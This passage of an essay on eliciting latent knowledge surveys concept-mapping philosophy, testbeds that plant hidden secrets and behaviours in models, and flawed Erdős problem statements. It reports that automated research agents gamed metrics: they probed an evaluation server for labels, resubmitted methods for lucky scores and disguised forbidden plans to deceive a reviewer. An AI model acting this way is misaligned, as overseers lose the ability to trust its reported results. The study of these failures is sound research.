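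The last approach is to treat a correct match as a hypothesis and weigh the evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate mapping in a million is correct, and that a correct mapping is ten million times as likely as a random one to fit people's expectations as well as this one does. The odds that this mapping is correct are then about 10 to 1. The human simulator also fits people's expectations, but only because it searches for a story that fits them. Once a judge knows this, the fit is no longer evidence that the mapping is correct. Using this idea therefore requires a general account of the reason a mapping fits. Christiano and colleagues consider this their most exciting approach, but say they have no good answer to what a reason is.

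### Could several mappings be equally good?

All these substitutes assume that there is a right correspondence to find. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave an argument for doubting this. He imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit". After working out the words for yes and no, she points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker says yes. When she points to an owl, the speaker says no.

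A second translator might have guessed "undetached rabbit part". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the same answers support this guess equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine held that the only facts about translation are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. If these fit both translations, there is no further fact, even a hidden one, for either translator to get wrong.

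Quine also had a general recipe for producing rival translations, which replaces every object with a stand-in and changes every predicate to match. For example, the stand-in for the diamond could be the whole of space and time apart from the diamond, and "is on the pedestal" would become "is everything apart from something on the pedestal". The new sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. Similarly, the noun in the Japanese phrase for "five oxen" can be read as "ox", or as "cattle" with another word working like "head of". The phrase comes to the same thing either way, and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that between the two accounts "there is no question of right and wrong".

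The best reply is that the rival interpretations Quine's recipe produces all assign the same truth value to every whole sentence. A reporter answers whole questions, so two descriptions that return the same value in every state of a model describe the same concept mapping. The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a recording hides the theft, so Quine's recipe cannot turn one into the other.

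Quine also made a stronger claim, which would matter for ELK, that two translations could fit all the evidence and still differ about what whole sentences say. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, there are no examples of this, except perhaps very artificial ones, and in late work Quine called it a "conjecture". A translation also has to preserve the links between sentences. For instance, anyone who accepts that the diamond is in the robber's pack will deny that it is on the pedestal. It is hard to see how two translations could preserve all such links and still disagree about the theft.

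Researchers also have evidence that Quine's translator lacked, because they can read a network's activations, change them and run it again. But Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched wrong algorithms to real networks, so researchers still need a reason to prefer some maps to others. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that a word refers to the most natural of the things that fit its use, but applying this idea requires saying what makes a thing natural.

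Carbon-14 is a small, real example of a tie. Quine's argument is therefore a good reason to expect ties where people have never had to choose, but it only weakly supports expecting them over whether someone stole the diamond.

### Which imagined cases count

The world a breaker describes only has to be possible. But the breaker's claim that training could produce a certain bad reporter has to be plausible, because otherwise breakers could defeat every proposal with absurd reporters. Nobody has a theory of which reporters training will produce, so the players have to rely on their sense of what is plausible.

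One proposal is to check a reporter for consistency by comparing its answers across many scenarios. A reporter that mentions tampering when a person could see it, but never in almost identical scenarios where nobody could, is probably a human simulator. To pass subtler checks, a bad reporter has to work out from the predictor where the human model makes mistakes, which might take more computation than answering honestly.

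The breaker therefore imagines a third model, slightly better than the human one and much smaller than the predictor. In the example that Christiano and colleagues give, the human model has size *N*, the third model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If the compute needed for a run is proportional to size, a billion runs of the third model take one five-hundredth of the compute of a single run of the predictor, so cheating takes relatively little compute. But the players don't know whether such a model would exist, or whether training would find a reporter that uses it. Christiano and colleagues say the argument is far from watertight.

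The game puts the burden of proof on the builder instead of defining "plausible". The drawback is that a case that is impossible for some undiscovered reason counts as much as one that is likely.

### Whether to define early

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), alignment researcher Adam Shimi warns against rushing to define such troublesome terms exactly. A researcher who is tired of vague arguments can write down a makeshift definition, then study the definition and forget the concept. Shimi had done this himself with goal-directedness, roughly the extent to which a system pursues goals. He had also argued that he did not need to look at how people would use the concept, but later decided he was wrong.

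Wentworth, who had pointed out Shimi's mistake, gives a historical example in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* Suppose that early in the twentieth century someone wants to measure how much information one variable contains about another, and the statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of their correlation. This definition is exact and looks sensible, but it can miss the information entirely. Let *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let *Y* = *X*². Then *X* determines *Y*, yet their correlation is zero. Claude Shannon's later measure, mutual information, gives 0.92 bits, which is all the information in *Y*.

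Philosophers know a general form of this problem. Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is similar and more useful. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) describes a tension between similarity and usefulness. An exact concept may teach us little if it stays close to the vague one, but if it moves away, what we learn may not be about the concept we started with.

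The opposite view is that nobody yet understands a concept if nobody can make it precise when asked. Vagueness can hide a contradiction, and trying to write a program often exposes it. Christiano and colleagues apply this standard to both players in their game. Shimi agrees that formal models are valuable and even advises philosophers and social scientists to build more of them.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because one can demand precision about a case without demanding a general definition. The Game of Life appendix specifies the right answer exactly for one imaginary world and never defines "correspond". Shimi's warning applies when somebody generalises from one such case. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth recommends having at least three uses of a concept, as different as possible, before trying to unify them. One could test a definition of "knows" on the program that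 prints 8,633, the robber with his recording, and the glider detector. If it gave sensible answers for all three, it would deserve more trust than one built for the SmartVault alone.

### Unfinished work and open choices

More research could make some of these terms precise. Researchers could define knowledge relative to a stated limit on computation and choose the limit to suit the purpose. A good theory of training would show which bad reporters are plausible. More work may also produce a procedure for recognising the right correspondence, although nobody has shown that one exists for every model.

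Carbon-14 and the ghosts are different because knowing all the facts may not settle them. One check is whether a judge who knew everything about the model, its training and the situation could answer the question. Such a judge could say whether the diamond was still in the vault, but could still be unsure whether carbon-14 counted as carbon. Demski's suggestion would turn some of these cases back into research, since researchers can study how people prefer to revise their concepts. Where people have no settled preference, somebody has to choose. An assistant can find these cases and work out what follows from each choice, but if it chooses without telling anyone, it has changed the problem.

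## Can an experiment with known answers stand in for a definition?

Researchers can sometimes avoid defining what a model knows by choosing its knowledge in advance. They train a model to hold some fact and to hide or misreport it, then score each method by how much of the fact it recovers. People who disagree about the meaning of "knows" can still agree on the score. The test still contains a working definition, because the experimenters have to decide what would get a full score.

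### Two early testbeds

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 21 + 34 = 65. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

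The experiment tested probes, which here are linear functions that take the activations at one layer and score how likely a statement is to be true. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Two kinds of probe fit the training data equally well, one that tracks the correct answer and one that tracks whatever the model is about to output, because these are the same for Alice. ELK involves a similar choice between two reporters.

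The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own mistaken labels set the floor, 0.53 on average. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice set the ceiling, 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, so the share of the gap that it recovered was

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

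For scoring purposes, the ceiling defines what the model knows as whatever a linear probe can extract from its last layer using correct labels. Dividing by the gap between floor and ceiling can also mislead. On the dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe only 0.04 below the floor would score −100%. Mallen and colleagues warn that such values are noisy, but an assistant told to maximise the average might still spend its time on them.

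Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a testbed closer to the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some commands, and three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The robber may leave a hard rock in place of the diamond, or rewrite the command that prints the contents. The diamond is safe if and only if the list still contains an object of type Diamond at the end.

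The method receives 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% are fakes that pass all three measurements even though the diamond is missing. The method never sees the correct answers for the untrusted programs. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random genuine case above a random fake.

The most successful idea was to train a probe to recognise when the measurements disagree, and to treat what it detects as a sign of tampering. This beat simple baselines on the diamond dataset, on stories about an AI system that must earn a profit, and on a dataset about edited text. On the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method beat the baselines by much. The methods' performance on the diamond dataset is unclear, because Roger and colleagues write in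 one place that none came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that four did.

They report two ceilings because each has a flaw. Retraining the whole network on correct answers may teach it something it did not know, which sets the ceiling too high. Training only a linear probe misses any knowledge that the network stores in another form. In the stories, GPT-4 supplies both the measurements and the "correct answer", which is its judgment of whether the AI system met its target, so a perfect score there would show agreement with GPT-4.

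### Secrets and hidden behaviours

Newer testbeds use models trained to withhold information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Both ordinary prompting and methods that read the model's activations could recover the word.

Later that year, the same researchers added two more kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One follows an encoded instruction and refuses to reveal it. The other gives advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that it knows the user's sex. The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that require those secrets, so "knows" here means roughly "can use". A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret with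 or without help from each method.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best methods were simple. One, called prefilling, starts the model's reply with "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's sex, although random guessing would get the sex right half the time. Methods that read activations helped less, but they usually did better than the baseline, in which the auditor sees only the question and the reply.

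Almost nothing worked on Taboo. An earlier draft of the paper had reported much better results for methods that read activations. The training data for that draft was almost entirely about the secret, which biased the model's activations toward it and made it unrealistically easy to find. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared. The earlier results were misleading about the methods even though the correct answer was known throughout.

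*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these testbeds. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. The table gives the agent's average success rate with various tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
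|---|---|
| Conversation only (the baseline) | 35.5% |
| Adding a direction for "honesty" to the model's activations | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's message, or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
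| Continuing raw text, with the same help | 58.0% |

Prefilling did very well in the earlier study but gave no advantage here until a second model helped the agent use it. This is probably partly because, unlike the earlier auditor, this agent could hold a long conversation even without prefilling. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent ignores or misreads.

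The results depended heavily on how the experimenters had implanted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the first group. Its advantage was modest on the second group, and largely disappeared when the experimenters used the stronger of their two methods for training models not to confess. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that learned to hide something without anyone intending it, so a single average over both is weak evidence of how well the tool would work on such a model.

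### AI agents with a score to raise

Anthropic gave AI agents a scored problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model must learn from a weaker model's labels. The problem is meant to resemble people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is again the share of a gap recovered, and Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while people recovered 23% in seven days.

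Bowkis and colleagues cite this work by Wen and others as an example of agents optimising alignment metrics. Another, more critical outside summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, describes one agent that guessed the most common answer to mathematics problems and another that probed the evaluation server for the labels. It also reports that the gains did not carry over to production. Both summaries are second-hand, so their details deserve some caution.

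A later study is much better documented. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. This title is narrower and more accurate than the earlier one on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

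The specification gave an agent a description of the fault, a model to train, the names of three to five benchmarks and the model's starting score on each. The agent had to produce a program that would train the model in about 30 minutes on one GPU. It could not use benchmark data, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use a larger model to generate training data. A separate program scored the result, and another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.

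For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

The agent had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method achieves 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting the third. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

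The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and human ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it somewhat too high.

The gains mostly held on tests that the agents had not seen. On a benchmark hidden from them, the leading method for every fault beat the untrained model. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in Petri's conversations they beat the untrained model in almost every comparison, though that is a fairly low bar. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a numerical target should cover more than one.

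Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, and Petri was also used for the comparison, so this result lacks the independent check that the others had.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the rate includes only the cheating that the monitors detected, and the same model did the research and the final review, so it may have missed the same problems in both.

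Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, also report that an agent reduced measured safety failures, including flattery and political bias. All these agents worked on faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge as a contrasting case that is hard to supervise.

### Answers the experimenters could not write down

In every testbed above, the experimenters could state the hidden fact in a few words, such as "gold" or "the user is female". The models had learned words for these things from human text. Prefilling relies on this, since a model can complete "My secret is:" only if it can put the secret into words. A model that represents the world through unfamiliar concepts might have no suitable words for the secret.

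The tests also cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator that knows as much as the experimenters, because both give the correct answer whenever the experimenters know it. On Mallen and colleagues' arithmetic, for example, such a simulator would answer every question correctly.

Mallen and colleagues reasonably reply that experiments cannot use questions that defeat human experts, because nobody could score the answers. Experimenters can instead use questions that experts can answer but withhold that expertise from the method, letting it learn only from easy questions or from less knowledgeable people. This does catch a reporter that imitates the less knowledgeable people. They add that a method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes.

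Roger and colleagues address the worry about human concepts by fine-tuning fairly small models to predict measurements. They do this instead of asking a large model what happened, because its answer may only reflect what people would think. Fine-tuning gives a model knowledge that it did not get by imitating people, which they consider a closer analogy to superhuman knowledge.

Roger and colleagues also argue that tampering may be easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge. If a system attacks two cameras and succeeds with only one, the recordings will differ, whereas if it fails to protect the diamond without tampering, they will match. Two fake recordings may also match, but for a different reason than two real ones. A method could look for these differences without fully translating the model's concepts. Roger and colleagues call the argument speculative and note that some kinds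 of tampering may never leave evidence. The problem of an unfamiliar ontology may also return because, as they note, the model may handle unfamiliar situations with an entirely different computation that has no shared step for "is the diamond still in the vault".

These replies justify running the experiments, but not much confidence about a model whose concepts nobody shares. No test score could satisfy ELK's worst-case standard. A low score is more informative, but it can still mislead. For example, prefilling did badly on Taboo partly because training had suppressed one English word, and it did notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

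More testbeds of the same kind would help less than one might expect from their number. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research results often share assumptions, so their errors are correlated and a large body of evidence can be weaker than it looks. Successes on 96 quirky models and 56 models with hidden behaviours all depend on the assumption that humans already have the concept being sought.

A more relevant test would give the model and the labels different ontologies. In the game of life, for example, experimenters could train a network to predict the grid, and train the method only on labels from an imaginary observer who knows about gliders but not cells. They could then score the method's answers in cases where the observer would be fooled. Because they can look up the true state of every cell, they would not need to understand the network first. However, they would still have chosen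 both ontologies, and the network might learn a different one.

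## What happened when AI systems were given flawed mathematical statements?

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of the effects of a faulty specification. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing why someone asked the question, then judge separately whether the proved statement is the one the questioner meant. Researchers can therefore count the answers that are correct but useless.

Much of the evidence concerns problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them in papers and letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched a website that collects them. Erdős stated some ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

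### Seven hundred open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind gave an AI agent, Aletheia, all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Over a week in December 2025, Aletheia wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checked them with its own verifier, which left 212 candidate answers. The team's mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a definite verdict on the other 200.

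| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) solved the wrong problem. Feng and colleagues call these answers "technically valid but mathematically vacuous". Many, but not all, were trivial.

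These totals come from the revised version of February 2026, which also reclassifies some of the 13 successes. Four are now classified as new and nine as already in the literature. In five of those nine cases, Aletheia identified the published solution, and in the other four it found a proof that people later discovered in print. The number of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts searched the literature. The total had also been substantially higher than 13. Two of the four new solutions settle only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

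The verdicts on correctness were not perfectly objective either. Five mathematicians graded one proof, and four accepted it. The fifth thought that a step the agent had called "standard" was not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team spent the most effort, though, on finding out whether a solution had already been published and whether it addressed the intended problem, neither of which can be determined with a proof-checking program.

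### Three ways to get a statement wrong

The most common cause was an undisclosed convention. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but Aletheia was not given these explanations. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two functions *f* and *g*. To find the additive convolution at 6, one adds up *f*(*a*) × *g*(*b*) for all pairs of numbers *a* and *b* whose sum is 6. The Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs whose product is 6. Either reading gives a meaningful problem, so an agent that picks the wrong one has no reason to notice. Including the site's conventions, which were missing from the prompt, would probably have prevented many of these errors.

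Transcription errors are harder to find. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a public collection of problems of the same name, describes one in Erdős-918. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂, in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. (ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes.) Erdős and András Hajnal included "at most" in 1968, but Erdős left it out a year later, and the omission reached Bloom's site. Without those two words, every such subgraph must have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. No graph meets that condition, because deleting all the edges between any ℵ₁ vertices leaves a subgraph that needs only one colour.

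Erdős-75 contains an error in Erdős's own wording, and here the answer was not trivial. The problem is whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ such that, for every ε > 0, every large enough finite subgraph with *n* vertices contains more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices of which no two are joined. Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite subgraph that needs *k* ≥ 3 colours has at least 2^(2^(*k*−3)) vertices. A subgraph with a million vertices therefore needs at most seven colours, since one that needs eight has more than four billion vertices. One of those colours must cover more than 142,000 vertices, no two of them joined. The number of colours grows so slowly with *n* that the condition holds for every ε.

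The proof was sound, the prompt matched the website, and the website matched a paper that Erdős published in 1995. Outside experts then told the team that the formulation in that paper was flawed. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in another 1995 paper and in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. The correction that Feng and colleagues print, for a stronger version of the problem, requires the whole graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices. Lambie-Hanson's theorem, as they quote it, does not limit the number of vertices. Their sentence introducing the correction mistakenly applies the new condition to the finite subgraph instead of the whole graph.

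Anyone who compared the three papers could have noticed the difference. Neither Aletheia nor the people grading its answer had a reason to compare them, because the statement made sense and the problem seemed suitably difficult.

### Three more cases

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved Erdős-124 in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. In an online discussion among Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, which came from two fairly obscure 1997 collections, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős had simply miswritten the later version. As weak evidence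 against this, he noted that the original paper doesn't mention the easy solution, so perhaps its authors had overlooked it.

Erdős-728 asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* both larger than ε*n*, such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than *C* log *n*. As originally worded, the problem has a trivial solution when ε is below 1. If *a* = *b* = *n*, both products equal *n*! × *n*!, and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *n*, which is more than *C* log *n* for large *n*. The repaired version considers only small ε and also requires the excess to stay below *C*′ log *n*, for any chosen *C*′ above *C*. In January 2026 two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, solved the repaired version with GPT-5.2 Pro and used Aristotle to check the proof. Setting *a* = *m*, *b* = *m* + *k* and *n* = 2*m* turns the divisibility condition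 into the statement that the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) proves the result in this form and places the argument "in the same vein" as earlier work by Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the problem among those that were open but minor.

Erdős-741 is ambiguous because "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, can be read in three ways. For some sets, this share does not approach a single value as more numbers are counted. The share of numbers with an odd number of binary digits, for example, keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. That set has an upper density of two thirds and a lower density of one third, but no exact density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a Google DeepMind agent disproved the exact-density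 reading of one part of the problem and proved the upper-density reading. The lower-density reading is still open.

Such details can disappear from summaries. News reports credited the same agent with solving nine open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems. For the other three, it had settled some parts, a variant, or some readings.

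### Exact statements that mean something else

Writing a problem in Lean removes its ambiguity but doesn't guarantee that the statement is faithful to the original problem. *Ground False*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a benchmark that pairs mathematical exercises with Lean versions of them. The auditors tried to prove or disprove each statement, and also used a language model's opinion and human review. They found that 104 of the statements (28%) were false, and that another 100 (27%) were not false but still failed to match the exercise. In six other benchmarks, they found that between 4.8% and 60% of the statements were unfaithful, and they concluded that most of the variation came from how carefully people had put each benchmark together.

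People had already tried to correct ProofNet. In 2024, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* reported mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries, after three rounds of reading the statements, searching for counterexamples and inspecting proofs found by an automated prover. The later audit's total of 204 suggests that this effort missed many mistakes, though the two teams may have used different standards or copies of ProofNet.

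A false statement limits the score an AI system can achieve, because no correct proof of it exists. A true statement that misrepresents the intended problem may do more harm, because a system can prove it and receive full credit. One entry in *Formal Conjectures* defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient is odd for every power of *x*. A polynomial has a zero coefficient for every power above its degree, and zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The corrected definition applies the condition only to powers up to the degree.

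The *Formal Conjectures* collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. Its maintainers classified 291 errors that contributors had fixed.

| Source of the error | Kind | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation into Lean | Behaviour of Lean's own definitions | 103 | Forgetting that the natural numbers include 0 |
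| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | 140 | Leaving out a stated condition |
| Original left something unsaid | Implicit convention | 23 | Leaving out "for all large enough *N*" |
| Original was wrong | Error in reporting | 15 | The missing "at most" in Erdős-918 |
| Original was wrong | Mathematical error | 1 | Erdős-728 |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291, or 87%, whereas most of Aletheia's misreadings came from conventions. The difference is partly one of method, since Aletheia worked from English and had nothing to translate. It may also reflect what is easy to find. Someone who knows Lean can spot a misplaced bracket without understanding the problem, but it takes an expert in the subject to recognise that Erdős meant something else. (The count of fixes also depends on who is counting. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives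 511 for the same collection.)

Careful human review still misses errors. For the *Annals* dataset, people translated the main statements of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal into Lean and reviewed the translations by hand. Two language models then looked for mistakes. They found translation errors in 11 statements and nothing of mathematical significance in 32. In the remaining seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. Specialists presumably supply such assumptions without thinking.

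AI systems also leave out conditions when they write the statements themselves. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes an audit of machine-written conjectures that provers had failed to prove. Experts proved most of the sample, and most of the 22% they could not prove lacked a condition, such as that a set is not empty.

### How to repair a statement

The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* use automated provers to check its statements for errors. Firsching's talk slides, *The Formal Conjectures repo* (2025), give the rule that a statement is probably wrong if it or its negation has a trivial proof. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove everything in the collection, and people inspect what it finds. According to the 2026 paper, the results mainly reveal faulty statements.

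Contributors also add test lemmas, simple facts that must hold if the definitions are right, and the collection has 2,144 of them. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 730* presents Erdős-730 as the question of whether there are infinitely many pairs *n* < *m*, such as 87 and 88, for which C(2*n*, *n*) and C(2*m*, *m*) have the same prime divisors. Its test lemma is that C(2*n*, *n*), the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*, is even, because each choice forms a pair with the *n* things left behind. If a prover refuted the lemma, something would be wrong with the definitions. The English version is stated "for all *n*", but the Lean version excludes *n* = 0, where the coefficient is 1.

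The entry also remarks in passing that *m* = *n* + 1 in every known example. The Lean version turns this into a claim about all examples, which AlphaProof disproved with the pair 10,003 and 10,005. Anyone who had relied on the remark to narrow a search would have missed such pairs. The main question was sound and remained open.

An easy proof suggests that a statement may be flawed, but does not establish it, however. Aletheia found a simple counterexample that settled Erdős-397 as Erdős intended it, and people later discovered that the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese competition. The faulty version of Erdős-75, by contrast, was hard enough to raise no suspicion. Provers catch errors that make a problem trivial, but people still have to look for other errors.

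Some repairs take several attempts. Erdős-978 originally asked whether a polynomial *f* has infinitely many values *f*(*n*) not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is no if some such power divides every value, so the revised problem excludes that case and also requires *k* to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. People found these conditions by trying to write the problem in Lean, and the correction went back to Bloom's site. The maintainers never alter a published version of the benchmark. They put corrections in the next version, so it stays clear which statement an earlier proof proved.

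*FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 formal conjectures. When a problem had several possible readings, Bloom chose the version that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest one. *Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the statements. An automatic system translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation against the original. An AI system must prove the exact formal statement or its negation, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a system when a conjecture turns out to be false.

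Some problems must be rewritten to fit this format. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark replaces the problem with three conjectures, one for each number. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. They acknowledge that a system gets no credit for reducing a conjecture to another famous open problem, even though mathematicians would value that result. Their approach rejects some useful answers to make the accepted ones trustworthy, and it relies on an expert whose judgement others accept.

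Checking statements in advance has already helped. In July 2026 a mathematician announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. A formal proof confirmed that the counterexample refuted the conjecture as stated in *Formal Conjectures*. Because that statement already existed, nobody could suspect that someone had adjusted it to fit the answer.

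### Does this apply to concept mappings?

The 79% figure is a poor guide to how often problem statements are faulty. An error often makes a problem easier, so a system that fails at almost everything will succeed mostly on faulty statements. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* gives a rough base rate, having found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were at least as hard as the intended problem, four could not be proved, and only three weakened the claim. The sample contained many simple tests and no open problems, so the rate among open problems may differ.

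Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems have a weakened statement. The success rates in this example are invented. A system that proves 90% of the weakened statements and 1% of the sound ones will produce 27 useless proofs and about 10 useful ones, so 74% of its correct proofs will be useless. If a better system proves the same 27 weakened statements and half of the sound ones, it will produce 485 useful proofs, and the useless share will drop to 5% even though the statements are no better.

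The mathematical evidence is more worrying for ontology identification, even though the 79% figure doesn't transfer, because nobody has yet solved the problem as researchers intend it. An answer that meets a written specification is therefore more likely to have exploited a fault in it than an answer to an easy problem would be. The alignment maps that found algorithms in untrained networks are an example. The rule about easy proofs also applies here. If a simple method quickly gets an excellent score, the specification's author should check the score before crediting the method.

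The faulty mathematical statements were mostly wrong or ambiguous, and few were vague. Erdős-75 has a definite answer even without its missing condition, and each reading of "density" turns Erdős-741 into an exact question. A request to find whatever in a model corresponds to "diamond", however, may have no exact reading until somebody supplies one. The closest comparison in the study by Feng and colleagues is the 12 ambiguous answers, some of them to open-ended questions, which the team left out of its percentages. The evidence therefore applies best to a concept mapping with a formal score, and is much less informative about what an assistant would do with a vague request.

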